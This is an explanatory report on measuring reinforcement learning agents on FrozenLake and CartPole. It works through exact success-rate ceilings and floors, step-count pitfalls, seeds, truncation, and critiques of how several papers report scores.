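# Success rates, step counts and small numbers of seeds in grid-world and cart-pole tests of reinforcement learning

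## The two tasks and how agents are trained and tested on them

FrozenLake and CartPole are small simulated tasks that researchers use to test reinforcement learning methods. In FrozenLake, a player crosses an icy grid without falling into a hole. In CartPole, a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Training an agent on either task takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer, which is much of their appeal. Papers that use them usually report a success percentage or an average number of steps, based on three to ten trained agents.

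Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. At each step the program observes the *state* of the task (for example, which square the player is on), chooses an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start state to an end, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper on the software library that spread both tasks, describes the aim as a high expected return per episode, reached in as few episodes as possible. This combines two aims, a good final policy and fast learning, but success rates and step counts usually concern only the final policy.

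### FrozenLake

The current rules are in the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a documentation page from the nonprofit that now maintains the software. The standard map has four rows of four squares:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal. The software numbers the squares from 0 to 15, row by row, and the player observes only the number of its current square. The four actions are left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step, including one into a hole, gives 0. The return of an episode is therefore 1 or 0, and a player that falls into a hole on its second step gets the same return as one that runs out of time.

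The slippery ice makes the task hard. By default the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3, and in each of the two sideways directions with probability 1/3. It never moves backwards, and a move off the edge of the grid leaves it where it was. The square in the second row, third column has a hole on its left and another on its right. A player that chooses "up" there slides into one of the holes with probability 2/3. Choosing "left" reduces that probability to 1/3, because the two sideways slips then lead up and down to solid ice. No action on that square is safer, and a player can slip onto it unintentionally, so even the best possible policy fails in some episodes.

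The task is also tiny. The player chooses an action on only 11 of the 16 squares, because the other five are the four holes and the goal. With four actions on each square, there are 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 policies that always take the same action on the same square. A computer can calculate the exact probability that any one of them reaches the goal without running any episodes.

"FrozenLake" in a results table can refer to several different tasks. The map can be the default 4x4 one, an 8x8 one with ten holes, or randomly generated, and a user can turn slipping off. Without slipping, the shortest route on the default map takes six moves and a policy that follows it always succeeds, so a score on that version is no evidence of performance on the slippery one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, a release in September 2025 also made the slipping probability and the rewards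 adjustable, without changing the defaults or the task's version number. The new slipping setting is called `success_rate`, but it is the probability that a single move goes the intended way. Elsewhere in this text, success rate means the share of test episodes that meet a stated success condition.

### CartPole

In CartPole, a cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. The program observes four quantities: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. At each step it must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives the rest of the rules. Each of the four quantities starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole starts at most 0.05 × 180/π ≈ 2.9 degrees from vertical. The attempt fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more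 than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Every step earns a reward of 1, including the step on which the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps.

CartPole has discrete actions, but its four observed quantities vary continuously, which makes it a different kind of problem from FrozenLake. In *Gymnasium*, the paper on the current library, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) class FrozenLake among the tasks that a plain table can represent, and CartPole among those with a simple physics simulation and continuous observations. A FrozenLake policy is a list with one entry per square. CartPole's states can't be listed this way, so an algorithm has to either fit a function (usually a small neural network) from the four numbers to a push, or divide the ranges into boxes and treat all the states in a box as one. It is also harder to calculate how good a policy is in CartPole than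 in FrozenLake, so researchers run episodes and count the steps.

### How an episode ends

An episode can end in two ways, and the difference often comes up when reading results. It *terminates* when an event in the task ends it, such as the player reaching the goal or a hole, or the pole falling. It is *truncated* when it reaches a time limit before the task has ended. OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate these, returning a single signal, "done", for both. Towers and colleagues split the signal in two in the successor library.

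| Task | Terminates when | Truncated after | Return at truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4x4 | player reaches the goal or a hole | 100 steps | 0 |
| FrozenLake, 8x8 | player reaches the goal or a hole | 200 steps | 0 |
| CartPole-v1 | pole or cart leaves its limits | 500 steps | 500 |
| CartPole-v0 (older) | pole or cart leaves its limits | 200 steps | 200 |

A CartPole agent gets the highest possible score when its episode is truncated at the step limit, whereas a FrozenLake agent has failed if its episode is truncated. Each CartPole step simulates 0.02 seconds, so the highest possible score represents ten seconds of balancing in the current version and four seconds in the older one.

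Whoever sets up the task chooses the time limit, and that choice can change what a test appears to show. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, ran one algorithm on Mountain Car, a related small task in which a car has to get out of a valley, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made the average performance look better and the differences between runs look smaller, because the limit capped how much a stuck agent could lose.

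### Where the tasks come from

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, used pole balancing to show what a learner built from two simple neuron-like elements could do. One element chose the pushes and the other predicted how well things were going. They took the problem from Michie and Chambers' earlier program, BOXES. Averaging a few runs on this task also dates back to 1983. In October of that year, Politis and Licata, in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, reran the learner with several different seeds and plotted the average of four learning curves. They also reported an error in the original team's program. After they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single sampling interval and the learner could not learn at all until they lengthened the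 pole from 0.25 metres to 10. In 2016, OpenAI Gym gave CartPole, FrozenLake and many other tasks a common interface. Brockman and colleagues promised a new version number whenever a task changed, giving the step from CartPole-v0 to v1 as their example. The Farama Foundation, which announced itself in October 2022, maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, whose version 1.3.0 came out in April 2026. Gymnasium's CartPole still follows the 1983 problem except for the reward. The 1983 learner received −1 at failure and 0 at every other step, a scheme Gymnasium offers as an option. With that scheme, a fall on step 10 and a fall on step 499 both give a return of −1, so anyone comparing CartPole returns has to know which reward each paper used.

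### Training

An *algorithm*, in the sense used from here on, is a learning procedure with all its settings fixed. Q-learning, one of the simplest, shows what happens in a training run on FrozenLake. The procedure keeps a table of 16 × 4 = 64 numbers, one for each square *s* and action *a*. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the rewards still to come after taking that action on that square. After each move, from *s* to a new square *s′* with reward *r*, the procedure changes one entry:

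Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

The maximum runs over the four actions *a′* available on the new square. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally takes a random one to explore. If every entry in the table starts at zero, they all stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. Value then spreads backwards from the goal, one square at a time.

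Whether an episode ends by termination or truncation affects learning as well as scoring. After termination there are no further rewards, so the term with γ drops out. After truncation, as Towers and colleagues explain, the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the estimate for *s′* should stay in. A program that confuses the two treats a CartPole agent that reaches step 500 as if it had dropped the pole.

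The discount factor is a setting of the algorithm, not part of either task's scoring rules. Patterson and colleagues recommend leaving such a discount out when reporting performance. In this report, "return" always means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

Each training run also needs a limit, set in steps or episodes. Patterson and colleagues favour steps, since a fixed number of episodes can give some agents far more experience than others. In CartPole, 500 training episodes contain 250,000 steps for an agent that never drops the pole, but 10,000 for one that always drops it after 20 steps.

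### From an algorithm to a reported score

Running an algorithm produces an *agent*, meaning one trained policy, which then crosses the lake. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a strain of laboratory rats and an agent to one rat. A scientist who wants to know how quickly a strain learns a maze tests several rats, because any one of them may not be typical. Agents from one algorithm differ too. A neural network starts from random weights, and each agent meets its own sequence of slips, starting states and exploratory moves. When the same group plotted 30 agents from one algorithm on a simple maze, the best and the worst were far apart. Changing a setting such as α gives a different algorithm.

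Suppose a researcher runs Q-learning five times on the slippery 4x4 lake, with identical settings but a different *training seed*, from 1 to 5, each time. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. The same program with the same seed makes the same "random" draws, so anyone with the code and the same software versions should be able to repeat run 3 exactly. Run 4 uses a different seed, so its draws differ. The researcher then switches off learning and exploration and tests each of the five trained agents for 100 episodes, using fresh *evaluation seeds*. If the agents reach the goal in 74, 71, 76, 69 and 75 of their episodes, they succeed in 365 out of 500, and the researcher reports a success rate of 73%.

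The 73% figure is based on 500 test episodes, five agents and one algorithm. One agent's episodes differ only because of their evaluation seeds, which control different things in the two tasks. Every FrozenLake episode starts on the same square, so the seed determines only the slips. In CartPole, the seed determines the four starting values, and the physics and the policy determine the rest, provided the policy always gives the same push in the same state. Training seeds can determine which policy the agent learns.

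Some papers do not run a separate test and instead report the returns that agents collected while learning. Patterson and colleagues call this online performance and mostly use it themselves. It is a sensible measure when how well an agent performs during learning matters. But it includes early failures and deliberate random moves, so an agent with an excellent final policy can have a poor online score. Online scores and test scores are therefore not directly comparable.

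## Success rate: what the percentage means

The success rate of a policy on FrozenLake is the probability that it gets the player from the start to the goal, given a particular map, slipping probability and step limit. This probability is fixed, and test episodes only estimate it. If the player reaches the goal in *k* of *n* episodes, the estimate is *k*/*n*. Another *n* episodes with new evaluation seeds will usually give a slightly different estimate.

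The online notebook *FrozenLake-v1* uses two different methods to find the best policy for the slippery 4x4 lake. Both arrive at the same policy, which the notebook tests for 100 episodes each time. The success rate is 77% in the first test and 70% in the second, and the difference is due only to the random slips. The policy's true success rate, worked out below, is 74%.

A tester also has to say how the agent picks its actions, because the same trained agent can get opposite scores depending on the method. Some agents assign a probability to each action, and the tester can either draw from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculated the effect of this choice on an agent trained on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. The agent had no chance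 of colliding with a falling object when it always took its most probable action, but it was certain to collide eventually when it drew its actions at random from the same probabilities.

### The best possible score on the slippery 4x4 lake

A success rate means little without its *ceiling*, the best score that any policy can reach under the same rules. On the slippery 4x4 lake, this policy reaches it when there is no step limit:

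```
←  ↑  ↑  ↑
←  H  ←  H
↑  ↓  ←  H
H  →  ↓  G
```

Most of the arrows point into walls or away from the goal. This works because the player never moves in the opposite direction to the one it chooses. On square 4, just below the start, there is a hole to the right. A player that chooses left there can stay put, slip up or slip down, but it can't move right into the hole. It makes progress only by slipping.

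Let *p*ₛ be the probability of reaching the goal from square *s*. It is 0 in a hole and 1 at the goal. On any other square it is the average of the probabilities at the three places where the move can end, which gives eleven equations:

```
p0  = (p0 + p0 + p4) / 3        p8  = (p4 + p8 + p9) / 3
p1  = (p1 + p0 + p2) / 3        p9  = (p13 + p8 + p10) / 3
p2  = (p2 + p1 + p3) / 3        p10 = (p9 + p6 + p14) / 3
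p3  = (p3 + p3 + p2) / 3        p13 = (p14 + p9 + p13) / 3
p4  = (p4 + p0 + p8) / 3        p14 = (p14 + p13 + 1) / 3
p6  = (0 + p2 + p10) / 3
```

The equation for square 0 reduces to p0 = p4. Substituting this into the equation for square 4 gives p4 = p8, and the equation for square 8 then gives p8 = p9. In the top row, p3 = p2, then p2 = p1 and p1 = p0. So seven squares share one value, *x*, because a player on any of them eventually reaches square 9 without risking a hole on the way.

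The other squares follow in terms of *x*:

```
squares 13 and 14:  p13 = (1 + 2x)/3,   p14 = (2 + x)/3
square 9:           p10 = 2x − p13 = (4x − 1)/3
square 6:           p6  = (x + p10)/3 = (7x − 1)/9
square 10:          4x − 1 = x + (7x − 1)/9 + (2 + x)/3
times 9:            36x − 9 = 19x + 5
                    x = 14/17 ≈ 0.824
```

In seventeenths, the probabilities on the map are:

```
14  14  14  14
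14   H   9   H
14  14  13   H
 H  15  16   G
```

No other policy does better, which follows from the same numbers if they are treated as points, with 17 for the goal and 0 for a hole. No action on any square leads, on average, to more points than that square is worth. For example, square 10 is worth 13, where choosing left gives an average of (14 + 9 + 16)/3 = 13 and choosing down gives (16 + 14 + 0)/3 = 10. The player's expected points therefore never rise above the 14 it starts with, whatever policy it follows. A player that reaches the goal with probability *P* has at least 17*P* expected points, so *P* is at most 14/17, or 82.4%, which agrees with the notebook's numerical answer of 0.8235.

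Under this policy, the player can fall into a hole only from square 6, which it first reaches by slipping upwards from square 10.

A policy that follows the shortest route to the goal from every square, and chooses down where two routes tie, does far worse. The same kind of equations give it a success rate of 43/960, or 4.5%. The policy calculated in Dive into Deep Learning's *Dynamic Programming*, a textbook chapter that uses this lake as its main example, reaches the goal about sixteen times as often.

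### What the step limit takes away

The standard task truncates an episode after 100 steps, so a policy that makes progress only by slipping may run out of time. To account for this limit, let *p*ₛ(*k*) be the probability of reaching the goal from square *s* within *k* more steps. With no steps left, it is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each *p*ₛ(*k* + 1) is the average of three values of *p*(*k*). For the policy above, 100 rounds of averaging give a success rate of 74.0%. The player falls into a hole in 16% of episodes and is still on the ice at step 100 in the other 10%.

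With a limit, the best action can also depend on how much time is left, as the textbook chapter explains. Suppose the player is on square 2, in the top row, with four steps remaining, and the goal is exactly four moves away, through square 6. The policy above chooses up, which can't lead to square 6, so it is certain to fail. Choosing down gives a 1/3 chance of the right move, and the player then needs three more such moves, so it succeeds with probability 1/81. An agent that sees only the number of its square can't make this adjustment, but this hardly matters, since even a player that knows the time left succeeds only about 74% of the time.

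That last figure comes from a correction to the software. Gym gave each task a "reward threshold", an average return meant to mark the task as solved. The thresholds were 0.78 for the 4x4 lake and 0.99 for the 8x8 lake. In March 2021 the contributor ZhiqingXiao pointed out in *FrozenLake* (2021) that no agent could reach either. ZhiqingXiao's code works backwards from the last permitted step, choosing the best action for every square and every number of steps left. It gives a best possible average of about 0.74 on the 4x4 lake and about 0.91 on the 8x8 lake, which has a limit of 200 steps. The maintainers accepted the correction. EnvPool, another library with the same tasks, lists the thresholds as 0.7 and 0.85 in its *Toy Text* documentation.

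The old thresholds could be reached without a step limit. On the small lake, the threshold of 0.78 is below the no-limit ceiling of 14/17 (about 0.82). On the large lake, the no-limit ceiling is 100% because a safe route exists. The top row has no holes, and a player that always chooses up there can only stay put or slide left or right, so it eventually reaches the right-hand corner. The right-hand column has no holes either, and a player that always chooses right there moves only up and down until it reaches the goal. The larger lake has the higher ceiling both with the standard limit and without it, even though it looks harder. Whoever set the thresholds may have ignored the limit, but this is a guess.

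In a short test, an agent can score above the highest achievable average by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 74% succeeds in 78 or more of 100 episodes in roughly one test in five. So a reported 78% on the standard small lake isn't proof of an error, but, say, 85% over thousands of episodes would mean the rules were different.

### The score of a player that moves at random

The *floor* is the score of a policy that chooses each action at random with equal probability. Slipping doesn't affect this score, because each move goes in each of the four directions with probability 1/4 whether or not the ice is slippery. On each square, *p*ₛ is now the average over the four neighbours, and a move off the edge counts as staying put.

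Write *b* for p0 and *a* for p3, the two upper corners. Nine of the eleven equations then give every other square in turn:

```
p2  = 2a                   p9  = (31b − 16a)/3
p1  = (b + 2a)/3           p10 = (46a − 4b)/3
p4  = (5b − 2a)/3          p13 = (116b − 104a)/3
p6  = (13a − b)/3          p14 = (317b − 296a)/3
p8  = 4b − 2a

square 10:  483a = 363b
square 14:  839b − 830a = 3
            b = 483/34,649 ≈ 0.0139
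```

Random moves therefore succeed 1.4% of the time. The step limit barely changes this, because random episodes are usually short. In the notebook's test of 100 random episodes, the player reached the goal four times, so the estimate was 4%, almost three times the true rate.

With both ends of the scale known, a score is easier to judge. One common method is to rescale it:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

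A random policy then gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. The five Q-learning agents imagined earlier had a combined success rate of 73%, which gives a score of (73 − 1.4)/(74 − 1.4), or about 0.99. Nearly all of their failures were unavoidable, because even the best policy succeeds only 74% of the time.

### Calculating instead of sampling

These figures can be calculated without running any test episodes. Once the policy is fixed, the probabilities of moving between the lake's squares are known, and the squares form a Markov chain. The probability of ever reaching a given square is then the solution of a set of eleven linear equations, which a computer solves instantly. Estimating a 74% success rate from a thousand test episodes would still leave an error of a percentage point or two.

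*Model checking*, the exact verification of a stated property on a mathematical model of a system, is a general method for such calculations. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) applied it to trained agents in *COOL-MC*, including one on the frozen lake. They trained a neural network for 100,000 episodes. Their tool then started at the first square, looked up the network's action there, added every square where that action could lead, and repeated this until no new squares appeared. A program called Storm then solved the resulting chain.

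Gross and colleagues give the calculated probability of ending in the water as 0.18. For the best policy it is 1 − 14/17 = 3/17 ≈ 0.176, which also rounds to 0.18. They give the probability of reaching the goal from square 10 as 0.76, and the best policy's is 13/17 ≈ 0.7647. Their network evidently matched the best policy, at least to two decimal places. The property they checked has no step limit, so the right comparison is 14/17, or 82.4%, not 74%.

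Their account is slightly off, though, in describing the agent as safe for the rest of the way once it has moved down from square 9 to square 13. An agent on square 13 that chooses right can slip back up to square 9 and face the same danger again, so its chance of success is 15/17, or 88%. If square 13 were safe, the equation for square 9 would become 2*x* = 1 + 13/17, and the chance of ending in the water would be 2/17, or 12%, instead of the 18% that Storm correctly calculated.

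Exact scores can also show shortfalls that are missed by sampling. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, trained a network on artificial decision problems and tested it on a version of FrozenLake. When they averaged sampled episodes, its learning curve appeared to reach the best possible value. When they solved the linear equations for its policies, they found that it had settled just below that value. They had defined convergence as getting 95% of the way from random to optimal, and noted that the network would never have met a threshold close to 100%.

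The method stops working when there are too many states. Gross and colleagues tried a 10x10 grid on which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. The full problem has more than a million states, and Storm ran out of memory on it. Fixing the policy made the chain small enough to solve, but building it took 52 minutes, and this also failed on a 12x12 grid. Gross and Spieker add that the policy must choose using only the current state, and that the states and actions must be discrete. FrozenLake meets both requirements, but CartPole has four continuous quantities, which rule out this kind of direct calculation.

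### Two things the percentage leaves out

A success rate counts an episode as a failure whether the player fell into a hole or ran out of time. A policy that chooses up on every square never leaves the top row, so it never falls in or reaches the goal, and its success rate is 0%. The shortest-route policy succeeds in 4.5% of episodes and falls into a hole in nearly all the others. It has the higher success rate, but anyone who wanted to keep the player safe would prefer the first policy. Reporting separate figures for goal, hole and out of time shows this difference and takes almost no extra work. For the best policy they are 74%, 16% and 10%. With no step limit, most of the players still on the ice at step 100 would go on to reach the goal and a few would fall in, so the figures would become 82%, 18% and 0%.

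The other omission is whether the ice is slippery. If it isn't, a policy that always takes the same action on the same square produces the same episode every time, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and one test episode is enough to tell which. If a researcher tests five such agents for 100 episodes each and reports 60%, three of them always succeed and two never do, and the 500 episodes give no more information than five would. On slippery ice, 60% could mean that each of the five agents succeeds 60% of the time.

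### Different lakes with the same name

The highest possible success rate depends on the map as well as on whether the ice is slippery. *Frozenlake benchmark*, the official tutorial by Pierré, trains agents on randomly generated maps of several sizes. The Farama Foundation's map generator guarantees a path to the goal, but a path with holes beside it may be impossible to follow safely on slippery ice.

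Two papers from 2026 show how much the versions can differ. Zighem and Vie kept the standard holes but changed the slipping, the rewards and the limit. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues) used the name for a much larger task, in which a moving point has to cross a lake by controlling its acceleration, and the ice sometimes turns that acceleration by 90 degrees.

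| Version | Map | Slipping | Rewards | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium default | 4x4, four holes | 1/3 as intended, 1/3 to each side | goal 1, otherwise 0 | 100 |
| Zighem and Vie | same holes | slip setting of 0.2 | goal 1, hole −1, otherwise 0 | 50 |
| Affinita and colleagues | continuous 36x36, about a third holes | push turned with probability 0.3 | goal 1, otherwise 0 | 700 |

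Affinita and colleagues studied agents that learn with help from an imperfect guide, which never reached the goal itself on this lake. Their method succeeded in 98.5% of episodes, against 27.6% for the best alternative and 0% for an agent that learned alone. That is a strong result on their lake, but it can't be compared with success rates on the standard lake, where 98.5% would be impossible.

Even the smaller change, to the slipping alone, moves the ceiling a long way. Suppose that a move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1, which is one natural reading of a slip setting of 0.2. Take the best policy from before, but choose up on square 6. With no step limit, the equations become:

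```
p13 = 0.8 + 0.2x,   p14 = 0.9 + 0.1x,   p6 = 0.8x
p10 = 0.8x + 0.1·p6 + 0.1·p14 = 0.89x + 0.09
0.9x = 0.8·p13 + 0.1·p10 = 0.649 + 0.249x
x = 0.649/0.651 ≈ 0.997
```

So the ceiling is at least 99.7%, up from 82.4%, on an identical map. (A 50-step limit would lower it again, because this policy is slow.)

### A case to work through: 0.2775 against 0.1517

When a paper changes the rewards, the number it reports may no longer be a success rate. *QnRL* (DeRieux and Saad, 2026) introduced a learning algorithm that runs on a simulated quantum circuit and compared it with C51, an established algorithm that uses an ordinary neural network. On FrozenLake the new algorithm scored 0.2775 and C51 scored 0.1517, which the paper describes as an 82.9% higher average score. If these were success rates, they would be 28% and 15%, both far below the ceiling of 74%.

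The scores are average returns under different rules. The map is a 4x4 grid with a limit of 100 steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -0.2 for stepping into a hole and -0.01 for any other step. Falling into a hole doesn't end the episode, so an agent can fall in twice, reach the goal and still have a positive return.

The task specification lists no slipping probability, but the results show that the ice was slippery. DeRieux and Saad describe an episode in which the C51 agent reached the goal in 21 steps with random exploration switched off. On ice that isn't slippery, an agent that always takes its top-rated action will loop forever if it returns to a square it has already visited, so it either reaches the goal within 15 steps or never does.

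DeRieux and Saad trained each algorithm with four training seeds and tested with ten evaluation seeds. They describe the scores as averages over ten seeds, which does not mean ten trained agents. The score of 0.2775 also can't be the average of just ten episodes. Every return in this task is a whole number of hundredths, so the sum of ten returns must be too, and 10 × 0.2775 = 2.775 is not. Forty episodes fit, since 40 × 0.2775 = 11.10. Most likely, DeRieux and Saad tested four agents for ten episodes each.

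This calculation of the best achievable score assumes the standard holes and the standard 1/3 chance of slipping each way. Let *v*ₛ be the expected return from square *s*, and let *x* = *v*₉. The best policy still gets safely from the start to square 9, which takes 18 steps on average and reduces the return by 0.18. On square 10 it now chooses down, despite the risk of slipping into the hole at square 11, because that hole is next to the goal and falling into it reduces the return by only 0.2.

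```
square 8:           v8  = x − 0.09
squares 13 and 14:  v13 = (0.92 + 2x)/3,   v14 = (3.86 + 2x)/6
square 9:           3x = v13 + v8 + v10 − 0.03,   so v10 = (4x − 0.56)/3
square 11:          v11 = (v10 + 0.79)/2
square 10:          3·v10 = v14 + x + v11 − 0.22, so v10 = (1.6x + 0.982)/3
together:           2.4x = 1.542,   x = 0.6425
start:              v0 = x − 0.18 = 0.4625
```

Changing the action on any square does not improve on this. Every square has a value above 0, so cutting an episode off at 100 steps can only lower the average. The average return therefore cannot exceed 0.4625, about half of the 0.95 that DeRieux and Saad give as the maximum. Their figure is the return of a lucky six-step crossing, which no policy can produce reliably on slippery ice.

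A random player with no step limit averages 45 moves that end on ice and 94/7 ≈ 13.4 that end in a hole before it reaches the goal. Its expected return, which serves as the floor, is 1 − 45 × 0.01 − 13.4 × 0.2 ≈ −2.14. The 100-step limit makes this somewhat less negative.

On a scale from −2.14 to 0.4625, the quantum algorithm's agents are 0.93 of the way up and C51's are 0.88, so both had learned most of what there was to learn. The 82.9% advantage is calculated correctly, but it depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If the task added 1 to the reward at the end of every episode, the agents would play no better or worse, but the advantage would shrink to 11% (1.2775/1.1517). The gap is 0.126 per episode, less than an agent loses by falling once. It looks larger when measured from the ceiling, which the quantum algorithm's agents missed by 0.185 and C51's by 0.311. With four agents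 on each side, some of the difference may also come from the training seeds.

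## Step count: when more is better and when fewer is

In CartPole, an episode's return is its number of steps, so longer episodes are always better. In the default FrozenLake, a short episode can mean that the agent reached the goal quickly or that it soon fell into a hole, so readers need to know how an episode ended to tell whether its length is good or bad.

Episodes of the two tasks also differ a lot in typical length, so comparing training budgets in episodes is misleading. *Advancing Quantum Reinforcement Learning with Differentiable Quantum Architecture Search* (2026) reports about 500 training episodes on CartPole and 3,000 on FrozenLake. CartPole episodes averaged about 130 steps and FrozenLake episodes 20 to 26, so the total number of training steps was similar, at about 65,000 for CartPole and 60,000 to 78,000 for FrozenLake.

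### Four policies on the slippery lake

The table gives exact values for four policies on the slippery 4x4 lake, using the rules in the Farama Foundation's documentation. The "always up" policy would never end an episode, so its row uses the standard limit of 100 steps. The other three rows have no step limit.

| Policy | Success rate | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.4% | 7.7 |
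| Shortest route to the goal | 4.5% | 5.1 |
| Always up | 0% | 100 |
| Best policy without a time limit | 82.4% | 48.7 |

The same method that gave the success rates also gives the lengths. Let *t*ₛ be the average number of steps still to come from square *s*. It is 0 in a hole and at the goal. On any other square it is 1, for the step about to happen, plus the average of the values at the three places where that step can end. For the best policy, the left-hand side of the map gives:

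```
square 0:  t0 = 1 + (t0 + t0 + t4)/3,  so t0 = t4 + 3
square 4:  t4 = 1 + (t4 + t0 + t8)/3,  so t4 = t8 + 6
square 8:  t8 = 1 + (t4 + t8 + t9)/3,  so t8 = t9 + 9
together:  t0 = t9 + 18
```

The top row works the same way and gives t2 = t0 + 15 = t9 + 33. Write *y* for t9. The remaining squares are then:

```
squares 13 and 14:  t13 = 3 + 2y/3,   t14 = 3 + y/3
square 9:           3y = 3 + t13 + t8 + t10,   so t10 = 4y/3 − 15
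square 6:           3·t6 = 3 + 0 + t2 + t10,   so t6 = 7 + 7y/9
square 10:          3·t10 = 3 + t9 + t6 + t14
                    4y − 45 = 13 + 19y/9
                    y = 522/17 ≈ 30.7
start:              t0 = y + 18 ≈ 48.7
```

The first 18 of those steps take the player only three squares, from the start to square 9. On squares 0 and 4, the policy pushes the player into the wall, which keeps it out of the hole beside square 4. The player then moves only when it slips, and on square 0 it stays put two times out of three. The default rewards don't penalize waiting, so the best policy can do a lot of it.

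No rule based on step count ranks these four policies correctly. The shortest-route policy takes the fewest steps but falls into a hole in 95% of its episodes, and the policy that takes the most steps never leaves the top row. The best policy's step count is between theirs, at a value nobody could pick out in advance. Step count doesn't separate that policy's successes from its failures either, since its successful crossings average 49.0 steps and its episodes that end in a hole average 47.4.

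When the ice is not slippery, the shortest-route policy reaches the goal every time in six steps. The policy that works best on slippery ice never leaves the start, because it pushes left against the wall until time runs out.

Some versions of the lake do make speed part of the task. *Evaluating Parameter-Based Training Performance of Neural Networks and Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) used non-slippery ice and took 0.01 off the return for every step before the goal. The six-step crossing earns 0.95 there, so fewer steps is better among agents that reach the goal. Among agents that fail, fewer steps still isn't better, even though it can earn a higher return. That version takes off 0.2 for a hole, so if a fall ends the episode, an agent that walks into the nearest hole on its second step gets −0.21, while one that wanders safely for 100 steps gets −1. *A Study on Optimization Techniques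 for Variational Quantum Circuits in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also changed the lake's rewards, mentions the fastest fall into a hole as a local optimum, so an agent can get stuck with very short episodes because small changes to its policy don't improve the outcome.

A step limit can also make speed matter. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) gave its agents only ten steps on a 4x4 lake, with a reward of 0.95^*t* for reaching the goal at step *t*. A six-step crossing earns 0.74 and a ten-step one 0.60. A policy that needs 18 steps to cover three squares would run out of steps before reaching the goal.

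### Counting only the successful crossings

On the slippery lake, leaving out failures and averaging the steps of successful episodes makes the comparison more misleading. The best possible policy takes 49.0 steps on average when it succeeds, compared with 11.2 for the shortest-route policy and 13.2 for the random player. By this measure, the random player is almost four times as efficient as the best possible policy.

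This is a selection effect, because each average covers only the episodes in which the player reaches the goal. The shortest-route policy risks a hole on six of the eleven squares where the player chooses an action, including both neighbours of the start, so its player rarely stays on the ice for long. It reaches the goal in few episodes, mostly those in which the ice happened to carry the player there quickly. The best policy also completes slow crossings, which raise its average.

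The step limit distorts this average too. With the standard 100-step limit, the best policy's successful crossings average 38.6 steps instead of 49.0, but only because the limit turns the slowest successes into failures.

A step count can also be low because the whole test ended early. In *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot-planning agent works through a series of tasks with a shared budget of steps, and the run ends as soon as the agent fails a test task or gives up. An agent that gives up immediately uses hardly any steps, so the paper scores runs on whether the agent solved every task as well as on the steps it used. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) treats a lower average step count on a simulated shopping task as a sign of higher efficiency, which is reasonable as long as the success rate has not also fallen.

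### Combining success and speed in one number

Research on robots that find their way through buildings has a standard answer to this problem. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. For *N* test episodes it is

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is 1 if episode *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A failure scores 0. A success by the shortest path scores 1, and a success by a path twice as long scores 0.5. The working group behind the proposal gave three examples. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does one that always succeeds but takes twice as long as necessary. An agent with both faults has 0.25. The first two agents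 are very different and get the same score, so the group also suggested reporting other figures beside it, such as the number of collisions. The measure has lasted: *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls it a key metric.

Another method keeps the step count but records each failure as having used the full time limit, as *To Err is Robotic* (2024) does when a robot fails to lift an object. The next table shows all three measures for the four policies under the standard 100-step limit. For SPL, the shortest path is six steps, and every step adds one to the path length, even if the player doesn't move.

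| Policy | Steps, successes only | Steps, failures counted as 100 | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.2 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Shortest route to the goal | 11.2 | 96 | 0.03 |
| Always up | none succeed | 100 | 0 |
| Best policy without a time limit | 38.6 | 55 | 0.17 |

The 55 in the last row is 0.74 × 38.6 + 0.26 × 100 ≈ 54.6. Both combined measures rank the policies sensibly. But a policy that succeeds in 74% of its episodes has an SPL of only 0.17, which a reader used to navigation results would take as a sign of a bad agent. Most of the missing score is a penalty for taking the safe detour, without which the player would usually drown.

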